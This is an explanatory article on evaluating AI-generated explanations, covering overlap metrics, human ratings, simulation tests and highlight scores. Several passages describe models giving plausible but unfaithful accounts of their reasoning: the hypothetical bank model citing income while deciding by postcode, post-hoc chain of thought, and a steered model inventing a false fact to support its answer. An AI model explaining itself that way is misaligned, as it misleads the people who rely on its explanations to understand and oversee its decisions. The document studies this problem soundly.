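# How the Quality of Model-Generated Explanations Is Evaluated: Overlap with Human Rationales, Human Judgment and Simulators

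## What is being judged: explanations, predictions and three meanings of "good"

A language model that classifies a text or answers a question can also write a short explanation of its answer. Researchers have trained models to do this since the late 2010s, and today's chat models do it whenever a user asks. These explanations usually read well, but it is harder to say whether they are good, because people want several things from them. A good explanation might convince people, report what actually led the model to its answer, or help people predict what the model will do on the next case. An explanation can do one of these and fail at the others, and scoring methods differ mainly in which one they measure.

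Many of the studies start from data like the following example. The premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick," and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). This pair is labeled a contradiction, and a crowd worker explained why: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The pair comes from e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a dataset that adds explanations to an existing corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The workers saw each pair with its correct label, so they were explaining why the label is right, without seeing a model's prediction.

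The other common task is commonsense question answering, in which a model answers multiple-choice questions from everyday knowledge, without a passage to consult. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) introduced 12,247 such questions with five candidate answers each. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) added human explanations in a dataset called CoS-E. For example, to the question of what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the answer is "have fun", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

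### Marked words and written sentences

Explanations, also called rationales, come in two main forms. A highlighted rationale is a set of words or passages marked in the input. A free-text rationale is written in ordinary sentences. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) describe free-text rationales as not limited to the words of the input. The e-SNLI workers produced both forms. They first highlighted the words they thought essential to the label, then wrote a sentence that had to reuse at least half of those words.

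In the stick example, a highlighted rationale might mark "holds a stick" in the premise and "empty-handed" in the hypothesis. These are the right words to mark, but they conflict only because holding something occupies the hands. Neither sentence states this, so highlighting can't show it. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue for this reason that tasks of this kind need free text. However, researchers can test highlighted words by deleting them from the input and seeing whether the prediction changes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that they can't do this with a free-text explanation, because it was never part of the input.

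### Before the answer or after it

Models also differ in when they write the explanation. With $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}$ for the predicted answer and $z$ for the explanation, Sun writes the two orders as

$$\text{predict, then explain:}\quad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \quad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

$$\text{explain, then predict:}\quad z \sim p(z \mid x), \quad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$$

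Camburu and colleagues built both. In their predict-then-explain system, a classifier chose the label, and the explanation generator received that label as its first word. In the reverse system, one network wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and a second network predicted the label from the explanation alone. This is stricter than the formula, which lets the second step use $x$ as well. Rajani and colleagues call explaining first "reasoning" and explaining afterwards "rationalization". Chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its final answer, is also explain-first, but a single model produces both the explanation and the answer.

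An explanation written before the answer need not have helped produce it, although the names suggest that it did. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, took five instruction-tuned models of up to nine billion parameters and recorded their internal activations at the last token before the chain of thought began. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the eventual yes-or-no answer from those activations, and scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and on judging whether a social interaction is acceptable, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on the plausibility of sentences about sports. So on these tasks, the activations already contained much of the information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. Logical deduction was the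 exception, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88, and it was also the task on which chain of thought generally raised accuracy most.

The probe might have detected only something correlated with the answer, so Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one case the altered model falsely stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. The models are small by current standards, and such pushes rarely changed anything in a reasoning model they also tested. Still, whether an explanation comes before or after the answer is weak evidence of its role in the computation. Even an explanation written after the answer may accurately describe how the model reached it.

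### Plausible, faithful, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. Most later work uses these definitions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) specifies that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

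The third quality is usefulness for prediction. Its technical name is simulatability, and Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, define it for models: a model is simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. A good explanation, in this sense, makes the model easier to predict. Researchers call whoever does the predicting the simulator, which may be a person or another model, and they measure the benefit as a difference:

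$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

If a simulator predicts 70 of 100 outputs correctly from the inputs alone, and 78 after reading the explanations, the gain is 8 percentage points. A prediction is correct if it matches the output of the task model, the model whose prediction needs explaining. If the task model wrongly labels the stick pair "neutral", then "neutral" is the correct prediction for the simulator.

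An explanation can be good in one of these senses and bad in another. For example, a hypothetical bank's model refuses every applicant from certain postcodes and ignores income. With one refusal, it outputs the explanation "The applicant's income is too low to cover the repayments." A loan officer would find this plausible because banks often refuse people for that reason. But the explanation is unfaithful, because income played no part in the decision. The model would still refuse the applicant if their income doubled and their postcode stayed the same.

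How useful the sentence is depends on which applicants the observer is asked about. If people in the refused postcodes mostly earn little, an observer who believes the sentence will predict many of the model's other decisions correctly, perhaps more than she would have without it. But she will be wrong about well-paid applicants from those postcodes. An explanation naming the postcode would be faithful and very useful, though many people would call it a terrible reason for refusing a loan. A full printout of the model's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but would help nobody.

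Hase and Bansal had students rate explanations produced by five methods of explaining classifiers, and found that the ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped the students in a simulation test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes self-explanations, which language models give for their own answers, as "highly plausible, questionably faithful", and warns that the plausibility can hide the lack of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

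Researchers disagree about whether usefulness is separate from faithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) treat usefulness as a test of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) accepts that simulatability can count as a special case of faithfulness but uses it to measure usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of inferring faithfulness from any benefit to users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the system works.

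Their target is a user's success at her own task, such as knowing when to rely on the system, and predicting the model is a more demanding test than that. They also list, among the field's working assumptions, that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. The loan case suggests that the value of a prediction test depends a good deal on which inputs the experimenter picks. Success on ordinary applicants shows little about faithfulness, because income and postcode are correlated among them. If the experimenter chooses applicants for whom the two diverge, a failure to predict the model's decisions is strong evidence against the explanation.

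### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Studies use these proxies because nearly all of them lack a known set of real reasons to compare the explanation with. Developers do not write a language model's strategies by hand. The model learns them in training, and they are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word it produces. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), these strategies are inscrutable even to the developers. Researchers can inspect the numbers in every computation, but they cannot tell from a list of numbers whether income mattered.

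People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, and for similar reasons nobody can collect a reliable set of faithful examples to train on. Human-written explanations do not solve this problem, because the worker who wrote about the stick was giving a reason for the label, and a network may reach the same label because "empty-handed" often appears in contradictions. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), which trained a model to output a label followed by an explanation, concedes that the model might simply make up something that sounds reasonable. It adds that people are black boxes in the same sense, and that we ask them to explain themselves anyway. That is a fair argument for letting models produce explanations, but it does not show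 that the explanations are true.

Experiments can partly uncover how a model reached its prediction. In one test that Sun describes, researchers insert a word into the input, and if the prediction changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. The test can catch an explanation that omits something important, but passing it shows only that the explanation covered that one influence. Other researchers have built tasks where they can infer from the output which intermediate steps the model must have computed. Sun cautions that this kind of "ground truth" is specific to the constructed task and may not carry over to other tasks and models.

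### What each kind of test asks

Suppose a task model labels the stick pair a contradiction and writes: "Someone gripping a stick does not have free hands." An overlap metric compares this sentence with the crowd worker's reference explanation, typically using BLEU, a score for shared words and phrases. The two sentences make the same point but share few words, so the score will be low. The comparison also goes wrong when the task model errs. If the model had predicted "neutral", it would score higher by explaining the human label than by explaining its own, as Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

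In a rating study, people judge whether the explanation supports the prediction. Narang and colleagues showed five raters the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and counted the explanation as good if most of them said it supported the label. The sentence about gripping a stick would probably pass. Rating avoids the problem of wording, but it still measures plausibility, so the bank's sentence about income would pass too.

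A simulation test measures whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two versions. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal reversed this second task so that the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the model's new output. Most later studies use their version.

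Forward simulation can give misleading results because a simulator can do very well by copying the answer from the explanation. When an explanation gives away the answer, with or without the input, this is called label leakage. For example, the crowd worker's explanation ends "so it is not empty-handed", and anyone who read only that could guess that the label was contradiction. Leakage is very common. When Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on e-SNLI explanations alone, it recovered the correct label 96.83% of the time. Hase, Zhang and colleagues adjust their score for leakage, but they do not regard it as a fault in an explanation, since human explanations leak most of the time.

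A counterfactual input makes copying harder. For example, the new premise might have the adult carrying the stick strapped to his back. If the contradiction depended on using the hands, the model should no longer predict one. An observer has to work that out from the content of the explanation, because the old label no longer determines the answer.

### How the methods developed

Until about 2019, researchers mostly relied on overlap scores and small manual checks. Camburu and colleagues computed BLEU, judged it unreliable for their task, and graded the explanations for 100 test examples themselves. In 2020, Narang and colleagues still reported BLEU, but alongside crowd ratings. Researchers also began using simulators that year. Hase and Bansal ran their tests on people, while Hase, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to replace the human observer for free-text explanations. Information-based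 scores followed from 2022. They estimate how much an explanation adds to what the input and the answer already convey.

In 2023, researchers began using general-purpose language models as simulators. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) helped define the task as judging whether an explanation logically entails an answer to a changed question, and excluded questions for which it entails none. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues ran five simulators on 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions for each of 18 task models.

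The older methods are still in use. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still divides the evaluation of explanations into plausibility and faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that most studies of plausibility continue to use human ratings or comparison with human explanations.

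## Scoring free-text explanations by overlap with human-written ones

The easiest way to score a generated explanation is to count how much of its wording it shares with one that a person wrote. Researchers took the tools for this from machine translation. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) starts from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. This is reasonable for translation, because the source sentence determines what a correct translation has to convey. A label leaves more room for different explanations, since two people can agree that the stick pair is a contradiction and give different reasons.

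### How BLEU works

BLEU compares n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four, it computes the n-gram precision, $p_n$, which is the fraction of n-grams in the candidate (the generated text) that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in a reference, because otherwise a candidate could score well by repeating a common word. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that is the word "the" repeated seven times, with the reference "The cat is on the mat." Because "the" occurs only twice in the reference, only two of the seven words count as matches, and $p_1$ is 2/7.

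The program then multiplies the four precisions and takes the fourth root. This is their geometric mean, and it is zero whenever one of the four is zero. The last step is a brevity penalty, because precision alone favours very short texts. For example, the candidate "of the" has perfect one-word and two-word precision against any reference that contains the phrase. With $c$ for the length of the candidate and $r$ for the length of the reference, the score is

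$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

The crowd worker's explanation of the stick pair, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed," has 11 words if "empty-handed" counts as one. Suppose a model writes the same sentence but drops "not". The sentence now states the opposite and no longer explains a contradiction. All ten of its words occur in the reference, so $p_1$ is 10/10. Of its nine two-word sequences, only "is empty-handed" is missing from the reference, so $p_2$ is 8/9. For three-word and four-word sequences, $p_3$ is 7/8 and $p_4$ is 6/7. The geometric mean of these four values is about 0.904 and the brevity penalty is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, so BLEU is about 0.82,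 which is very high for a free-text explanation.

Suppose another model writes "A person gripping something does not have free hands." This explanation is sound, but it shares only three words with the reference ("a", "not" and "hands") and no two-word sequence, so $p_2$ and the whole score are zero. Some versions of BLEU avoid a zero score by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers, but the paraphrase would still score far below the sentence that gets the meaning backwards.

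BLEU is meant to score a whole test set rather than single sentences. It adds up the matches over all the sentences before dividing, so one sentence without a match has little effect on the score. Papineni and colleagues acknowledge that scores for individual sentences often differ from human judgment, but they expect the errors to cancel out when several systems are compared using the same references. This requires the errors to affect all systems about equally. A model that has learned the annotators' favourite phrases will gain from them on every example, whether or not its explanations are better.

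### Looser ways of matching

ROUGE comes from research on summarization and emphasizes recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. ROUGE-L, a common version, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The sentence without "not" contains 10 of the 11 reference words in order, while the paraphrase contains only 2.

METEOR also allows inexact matches. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, pair up the words of the two texts one to one, first pairing identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. From the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of these pairs, they compute

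$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matched words}}\right)^{3}\right)$$

The fraction on the left is an average weighted mostly toward recall. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent in both texts, so the bracket lowers the score when the matches are scattered. The paraphrase's three matches are all isolated, which halves its score.

| | Reference without "not" | "A person gripping something does not have free hands" |
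|---|---|---|
| One-word precision | 10/10 | 3/9 |
| Two-word precision | 8/9 | 0/8 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| BLEU-4, no smoothing | 0.82 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| METEOR, exact matches only | 0.91 | 0.14 |

If METEOR's synonym step pairs "gripping" with "holds", the paraphrase's score rises only slightly, to about 0.19, because synonym matching can't relate "does not have free hands" to "not empty-handed".

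BERTScore goes further and compares meanings. It uses BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector reflecting the words around it. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, match every word of the reference to the most similar word of the candidate and average the similarities to get recall, then do the same in the other direction to get precision:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\, \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

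Here $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are the vectors of the reference's words, $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are those of the candidate's words, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In practice, even unrelated sentences get fairly high scores, so researchers often rescale the scores to put random sentence pairs at about zero. Zhang and colleagues show why comparing vectors helps, using the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

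This helps with paraphrases, but it may not help much with the missing "not", because every remaining word in that sentence still has an identical match in the reference. The score can fall only because "not" itself has no match and because its absence slightly changes the vectors of the other words.

*BLEURT* (2020) trains a model on human ratings to score text. It also starts from BERT, but before using the ratings, it trains BERT further on a large set of artificial sentence pairs. According to *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022), each pair consists of a Wikipedia sentence and a version altered by dropping words, by masking words and using BERT to fill the gaps, or by translating the sentence into another language and back. *BLEURT* then trains the model on human ratings of real texts, so that it outputs a rating for any pair of candidate and reference.

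Even a perfect measure of similar meaning would give low scores to some correct explanations, because the same answer can be justified by different reasons. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, gives the example of a picture with the question "Is the girl happy?" and the answer yes. One correct explanation points to the girl's big smile, and another to a goal that her team has just scored. These mean different things, so a good measure of meaning should give one a low score when the other is the reference. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, also note that valid explanations can differ in their reasoning as well as their wording, and that people and models may favour different lines of reasoning. More references would help, but most datasets have only a few explanations per example.

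### People and models on e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues ran an early test of BLEU on explanations. Each test example in e-SNLI has three human explanations, so they could score people the same way as models. They used the first two explanations as references. The third scored 22.51 out of 100, and their predict-then-explain model scored 22.40. By this measure, the model explained labels about as well as the crowd workers did.

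The crowd workers' explanations matched each other so poorly, and the model's score came so close to theirs, that the researchers judged BLEU unreliable for the task. They therefore graded the explanations for the first 100 test examples by hand, giving partial credit when an explanation mentioned only some of the necessary points. Among the 80 examples that the model had labelled correctly, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct.

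The low human score isn't unusual in itself. When Papineni and colleagues scored a human translator against two references, the translator got 25.71, hardly better than the crowd workers' 22.51. But the best of their three commercial translation systems scored only 9.30, so BLEU clearly separated people from machines. On e-SNLI, however, the best of Camburu and colleagues' models scored 27.58, five points above the crowd workers. This was an explain-then-predict system with an attention mechanism, which lets the network focus on particular input words as it writes. Only 64.27% of its explanations were correct, while a separate check found an error rate of about 10% in the human explanations.

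A likely reason is that e-SNLI explanations are repetitive. Kunz and colleagues note that many explanations of contradictions say that someone cannot do one thing and another at the same time, and fill in the rest from the two sentences. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of explanations learns the most common phrasing, so its explanations often share word sequences with at least one reference. An individual crowd worker is more likely to use their own phrasing.

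Although BLEU was misleading about how the models compared with people, it ranked the three models in the same order as the manual grading. The explain-then-predict system without attention fell between the others on both measures, with a BLEU score of 24.14 and 49.8% of explanations correct. This agreement is only modest evidence for BLEU, since two unrelated rankings of three models will agree one time in six by chance. Later studies compared the scores with far more ratings.

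### Correlation with human ratings

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, asked 85 people to explain three Bayesian networks in their own words. These are diagrams that show which events influence which others. In one, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. A different group rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and for clarity, and the researchers kept the responses of 56 raters. They named the collection ExBAN. People wrote all of the explanations, so the study tests whether better explanations get higher automatic scores, and it doesn't involve a model's predictions.

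Raters often disagreed, so Clinciu and colleagues dropped every explanation without a clear majority of good or bad ratings, which left 142. For references they chose explanations that had received top marks on both qualities. They computed the Spearman correlation between each automatic score and the median human rating, which is 1 if the two rank the explanations identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The highest correlation for informativeness was 0.39, for BLEURT, and BLEU-4 reached only 0.13. These correlations are probably higher than they would be with all the explanations included, because the researchers had removed the ones that people found hard to judge.

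Two explanations of a diagram about farm produce show how the scores go wrong. One participant explained that cost depends on the harvest and subsidies, and determines whether anyone buys the product. This explanation received 7 for both informativeness and clarity. Another participant wrote "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" and received 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. The good explanation scored 0.12 on ROUGE-L and the bad one 0.24. Both scored 0.20 on BERTScore. Only BLEURT scored the good one clearly higher, at 0.51 against 0.30.

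*e-ViL* tested four models on three datasets in a much larger study, this time of model-generated explanations. VQA-X contains questions about images. VCR contains questions about film scenes that often require guessing people's motives or what will happen next. e-SNLI-VE adapts e-SNLI by replacing each premise with the photograph it describes.

Their rating procedure is more careful than most. Each annotator first answered the question herself, and the researchers discarded her ratings if she got it wrong. She then saw two explanations, one from the dataset and one from a model, without knowing which was which. For each, she said whether it justified the answer, given the image and the question, by choosing yes (1), weak yes (2/3), weak no (1/3) or no (0). The instructions ruled out explanations that merely restated the answer. Three annotators rated each explanation, and the researchers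 averaged their scores.

This procedure distinguished human explanations from model-generated ones, which BLEU had failed to do on e-SNLI. Human explanations averaged 79.3 out of 100, and those of the best model, the researchers' own e-UG, averaged 68.5. The study compared the automatic scores with human ratings for 3,566 generated explanations. The table gives Spearman correlations from both studies.

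| | ExBAN, informativeness | ExBAN, clarity | All three image datasets | VQA-X | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.29 means that the score accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how people ranked the explanations. The newer scores generally do better, but the dataset matters more than the choice of score. Even BLEU-4 on VQA-X correlates far better with human ratings than BERTScore does on VCR. *e-ViL* suggests that this is because explanations in VCR are more complex and speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same answer. If so, overlap works best when the answer needs little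 explanation. Many explanations in VQA-X are easy to guess without the image, such as "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" for the answer "surfing".

A metric that correlates weakly with human judgments of single texts can still rank whole systems well. Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR's correlation with human judgments of Chinese-to-English translation was 0.964 when they compared average scores for whole systems, but only 0.331 when they compared individual sentences. This could explain why BLEU ordered the e-SNLI models correctly despite its faults.

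On the image datasets, though, the averages were often wrong too. The researchers combined BERTScore with four word-overlap scores into a single number for each model. On VCR, this score put FME, an older model, well ahead of e-UG (34.8 to 27.6), but people ranked e-UG first and FME third. On VQA-X, the model that people ranked second had the lowest combined score. The combined score identified the best model on two of the three datasets, so it has some value, but it isn't a safe basis for claiming that one system explains better than another.

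### When the task model is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the reference explains the model's answer, which is false when the model errs. Suppose the task model labels the stick pair "neutral" and writes "The adult may put it down before leaving." This supports the prediction and might help a reader see where the model went wrong. But the crowd worker was explaining why the pair is a contradiction, and the two sentences share almost no words except "it". If the model kept its neutral label but output the crowd worker's sentence, it would get a perfect BLEU score for an explanation that contradicts its answer.

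BERTScore and BLEURT don't fix this, because the human-written explanation supports a different answer from the model's. A metric that measured meaning better would penalize the model's explanation of its own answer more reliably.

Researchers usually deal with the problem by leaving out explanations of wrong answers. Camburu and colleagues counted correct explanations only where the label was right, and *e-ViL* collected ratings only for correct answers, so its correlations cover only those cases. *e-ViL* also reports an overall score, which is the average explanation score multiplied by the model's accuracy on the task. On VCR, e-UG answered 69.8% of questions correctly and its explanations scored 65.1, so its overall score is 45.5. This is equivalent to giving every explanation of a wrong answer a zero. The paper calls this a simplifying assumption, and it makes sense for a benchmark that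 rewards right answers with good reasons.

Overlap scoring is much less sensible for judging explanations of a model's behaviour, because errors are often what people most want explained. Camburu and colleagues describe an example whose correct label was "entailment", but their model ignored the detail "facing the camera" and predicted "neutral". Its explanation would have been right without that detail. The explanation could show a developer what the model had missed, but it would score low against a reference written for "entailment".

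Leaving out errors also complicates comparisons between models, since each model gets different questions right. Using only the questions that every model answered correctly would favour those the weakest model could handle. *e-ViL* therefore shuffled the test examples once and took the first 300 that each model answered correctly, so the samples overlapped but were not identical. Kunz and colleagues propose generating several explanations for each example and picking one that accompanies a correct prediction. This would keep the examples the same for every model, but it would hide even more of the model's mistakes.

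Even when a model's prediction is correct, the model may have reached it for a different reason from the crowd worker's, so overlap can't show that its explanation is faithful, however well the metric captures meaning.

Overlap also seems to be a poor guide to usefulness. Kunz and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on commonsense questions. They trained one only to write explanations and the other to predict labels as well. The first model's explanations were closer to the human ones, with a BERTScore of 0.31 against 0.25, though wrong predictions may have contributed to the second model's lower score. The researchers then tested whether the explanations helped a separate classifier, trained on explanations from the same source, answer the questions. Its accuracy was 46.0% with the first set and 46.8% with the second, so the closer match to human explanations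 brought no advantage. Helping a classifier find the right answer is different from helping to predict the task model's output, but Hase, Zhang and colleagues likewise found no correlation between BLEU and their simulatability score.

### Why researchers still use these scores

The main argument for overlap scores has always been practical. Papineni and colleagues wanted developers to be able to check the effect of daily changes to a translation system, but human evaluations could take weeks or months. An automatic score takes almost no time or money to rerun, and a fixed version always gives the same result for the same text. A large drop in BLEU is a useful warning that a recent change may have broken the explanation generator.

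*e-ViL* used a combined automatic score to choose training settings, even though it found automatic scores weak. Having people rate one model on one dataset cost between 108 and 117 dollars. That is affordable for a final evaluation, but testing three batch sizes with three learning rates this way would have cost about 1,000 dollars per model and dataset, so human raters judged only the finished models. This is a sensible division of labour, but if the automatic score is higher for explanations that imitate the references, developers will select for imitation before any person sees the results.

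Some researchers have since kept BLEU as one of several measurements. In *Situated Natural Language Explanations*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) computed it for explanations of commonsense questions, alongside length, variety of vocabulary, how concrete the words are, and two scores from other language models that estimate how convincing or acceptable the explanation is. They argue that the quality of an explanation depends on its audience. A customer in a hurry may want to know only that a bicycle helmet makes riding safer, while a careful one may want to know what the law requires, so no single reference explanation can suit both.

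BERTScore was still in use in 2026, when *COMPASS*, which presents an "explainable agentic framework", used it as an alternative to counting shared n-grams. But all of these scores need a human-written explanation for every example, and most questions that people ask a chat model don't have one.

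## Highlighted passages, and how good the human references are

Highlighted rationales are easier to compare than sentences, because the person and the model choose from the same words. A program only has to count the words that both of them marked. With $M$ for the set of words that the model marked and $H$ for the set that the person marked, the scores are

$$P = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}, \qquad R = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

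Precision, $P$, falls when the model marks words that the person did not mark, and recall, $R$, falls when it misses words that the person marked. Token F1 combines the two into one score, where a token is a word or piece of a word.

For the stick pair, suppose the human highlights are "holds a stick" and "empty-handed", four words in all, and a model highlights "black holds a stick" and "walking away, empty-handed". The model's seven words include all four human ones, so precision is 4/7, recall is 1 and token F1 is 0.73.

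Intersection-over-union (IOU) compares whole passages. It divides the number of words that two passages share by the number of words that appear in either. The model's first passage shares three words with "holds a stick" out of four in total, so its IOU is 0.75. The second passage's IOU is 1/3. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, count two passages as a match if their IOU is above 0.5. They don't require an exact match because one extra word would prevent one, usually without changing the meaning. By their rule, one of the model's two passages matches one of the two human passages, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

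### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets with human highlights, which DeYoung and colleagues converted to a common format so researchers could compare methods across tasks. The inputs range from single sentences to full reports of clinical trials. In the table, human agreement is the average F1 between an annotator's highlights and a reference, and the last column shows the best token F1 among the passage-selecting systems DeYoung and colleagues tested.

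| Dataset | What the model decides | Average tokens | Human agreement | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a treatment changed an outcome | 4,761 | not measured | 0.47 |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes-or-no question | 3,583 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive | 774 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| FEVER | whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
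| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer is true | 303 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CoS-E | the answer to a commonsense question | 28 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| e-SNLI | entailment, contradiction or neutral | 16 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

How well people agree with each other gives a rough ceiling for the systems. On FEVER, the best system agreed with the human highlights almost as well as people agreed with each other, though the human figure comes from only 24 documents. On BoolQ, the best system fell far short of the human figure.

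Token F1 and IOU can rank systems in opposite orders. On Movie Reviews, a system trained only on the labels got a token F1 of 0.322, while a version also trained on human highlights got 0.285. But the second version had the higher IOU, 0.124 compared with 0.012. The first system probably marked many of the right words in fragments too short to match a human-highlighted passage.

### Testing whether the model used the words

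Because agreement with people measures only plausibility, DeYoung and colleagues added two scores for faithfulness. With $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and $r$ for the marked words,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the researcher deletes the marked words, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when the model receives only the marked words, so a low value is good. If a model is 90% confident that the stick pair is a contradiction, 30% confident without the marked words and 85% confident with only the marked words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05.

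The researchers applied these scores to methods that rate the importance of every word. One used attention weights, which show how strongly the network weights each word when it combines the words. Another was LIME, which changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Attention ranked the human-marked words higher than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had better comprehensiveness on all seven. On MultiRC, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.213 on average. Deleting the words that attention ranked highest lowered it by 0.036, hardly more than deleting random words (0.029). A researcher who chose between the two methods by their agreement with people would often have picked the less faithful one.

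### Human highlights as a standard

Annotators' highlights depend on their instructions. Wiegreffe and Marasović observe that most instructions require only enough evidence to justify the label. In their example, a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and ends with the reviewer refusing to "waste any more words on it". An annotator might mark only the first phrase, because it is enough to justify the label. A model that marks both phrases has found more of the evidence, but against that annotation its precision is 2/8 and its token F1 is 0.4. DeYoung and colleagues addressed this by collecting exhaustive highlights for some of the test data.

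e-SNLI has stricter rules. Camburu and colleagues required at least one marked word in the premise for entailment, and at least one in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs they allowed highlights only in the hypothesis, partly to keep workers from confusing the two sentences. A model that marks a relevant premise word in a neutral pair therefore loses precision because of a rule of the annotation form.

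Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured how human highlights score on faithfulness. They trained four kinds of classifier on six datasets and found that the highlights often scored poorly. RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT and the most accurate of the four on most datasets, usually depended on more than the marked words. In five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forest classifiers.

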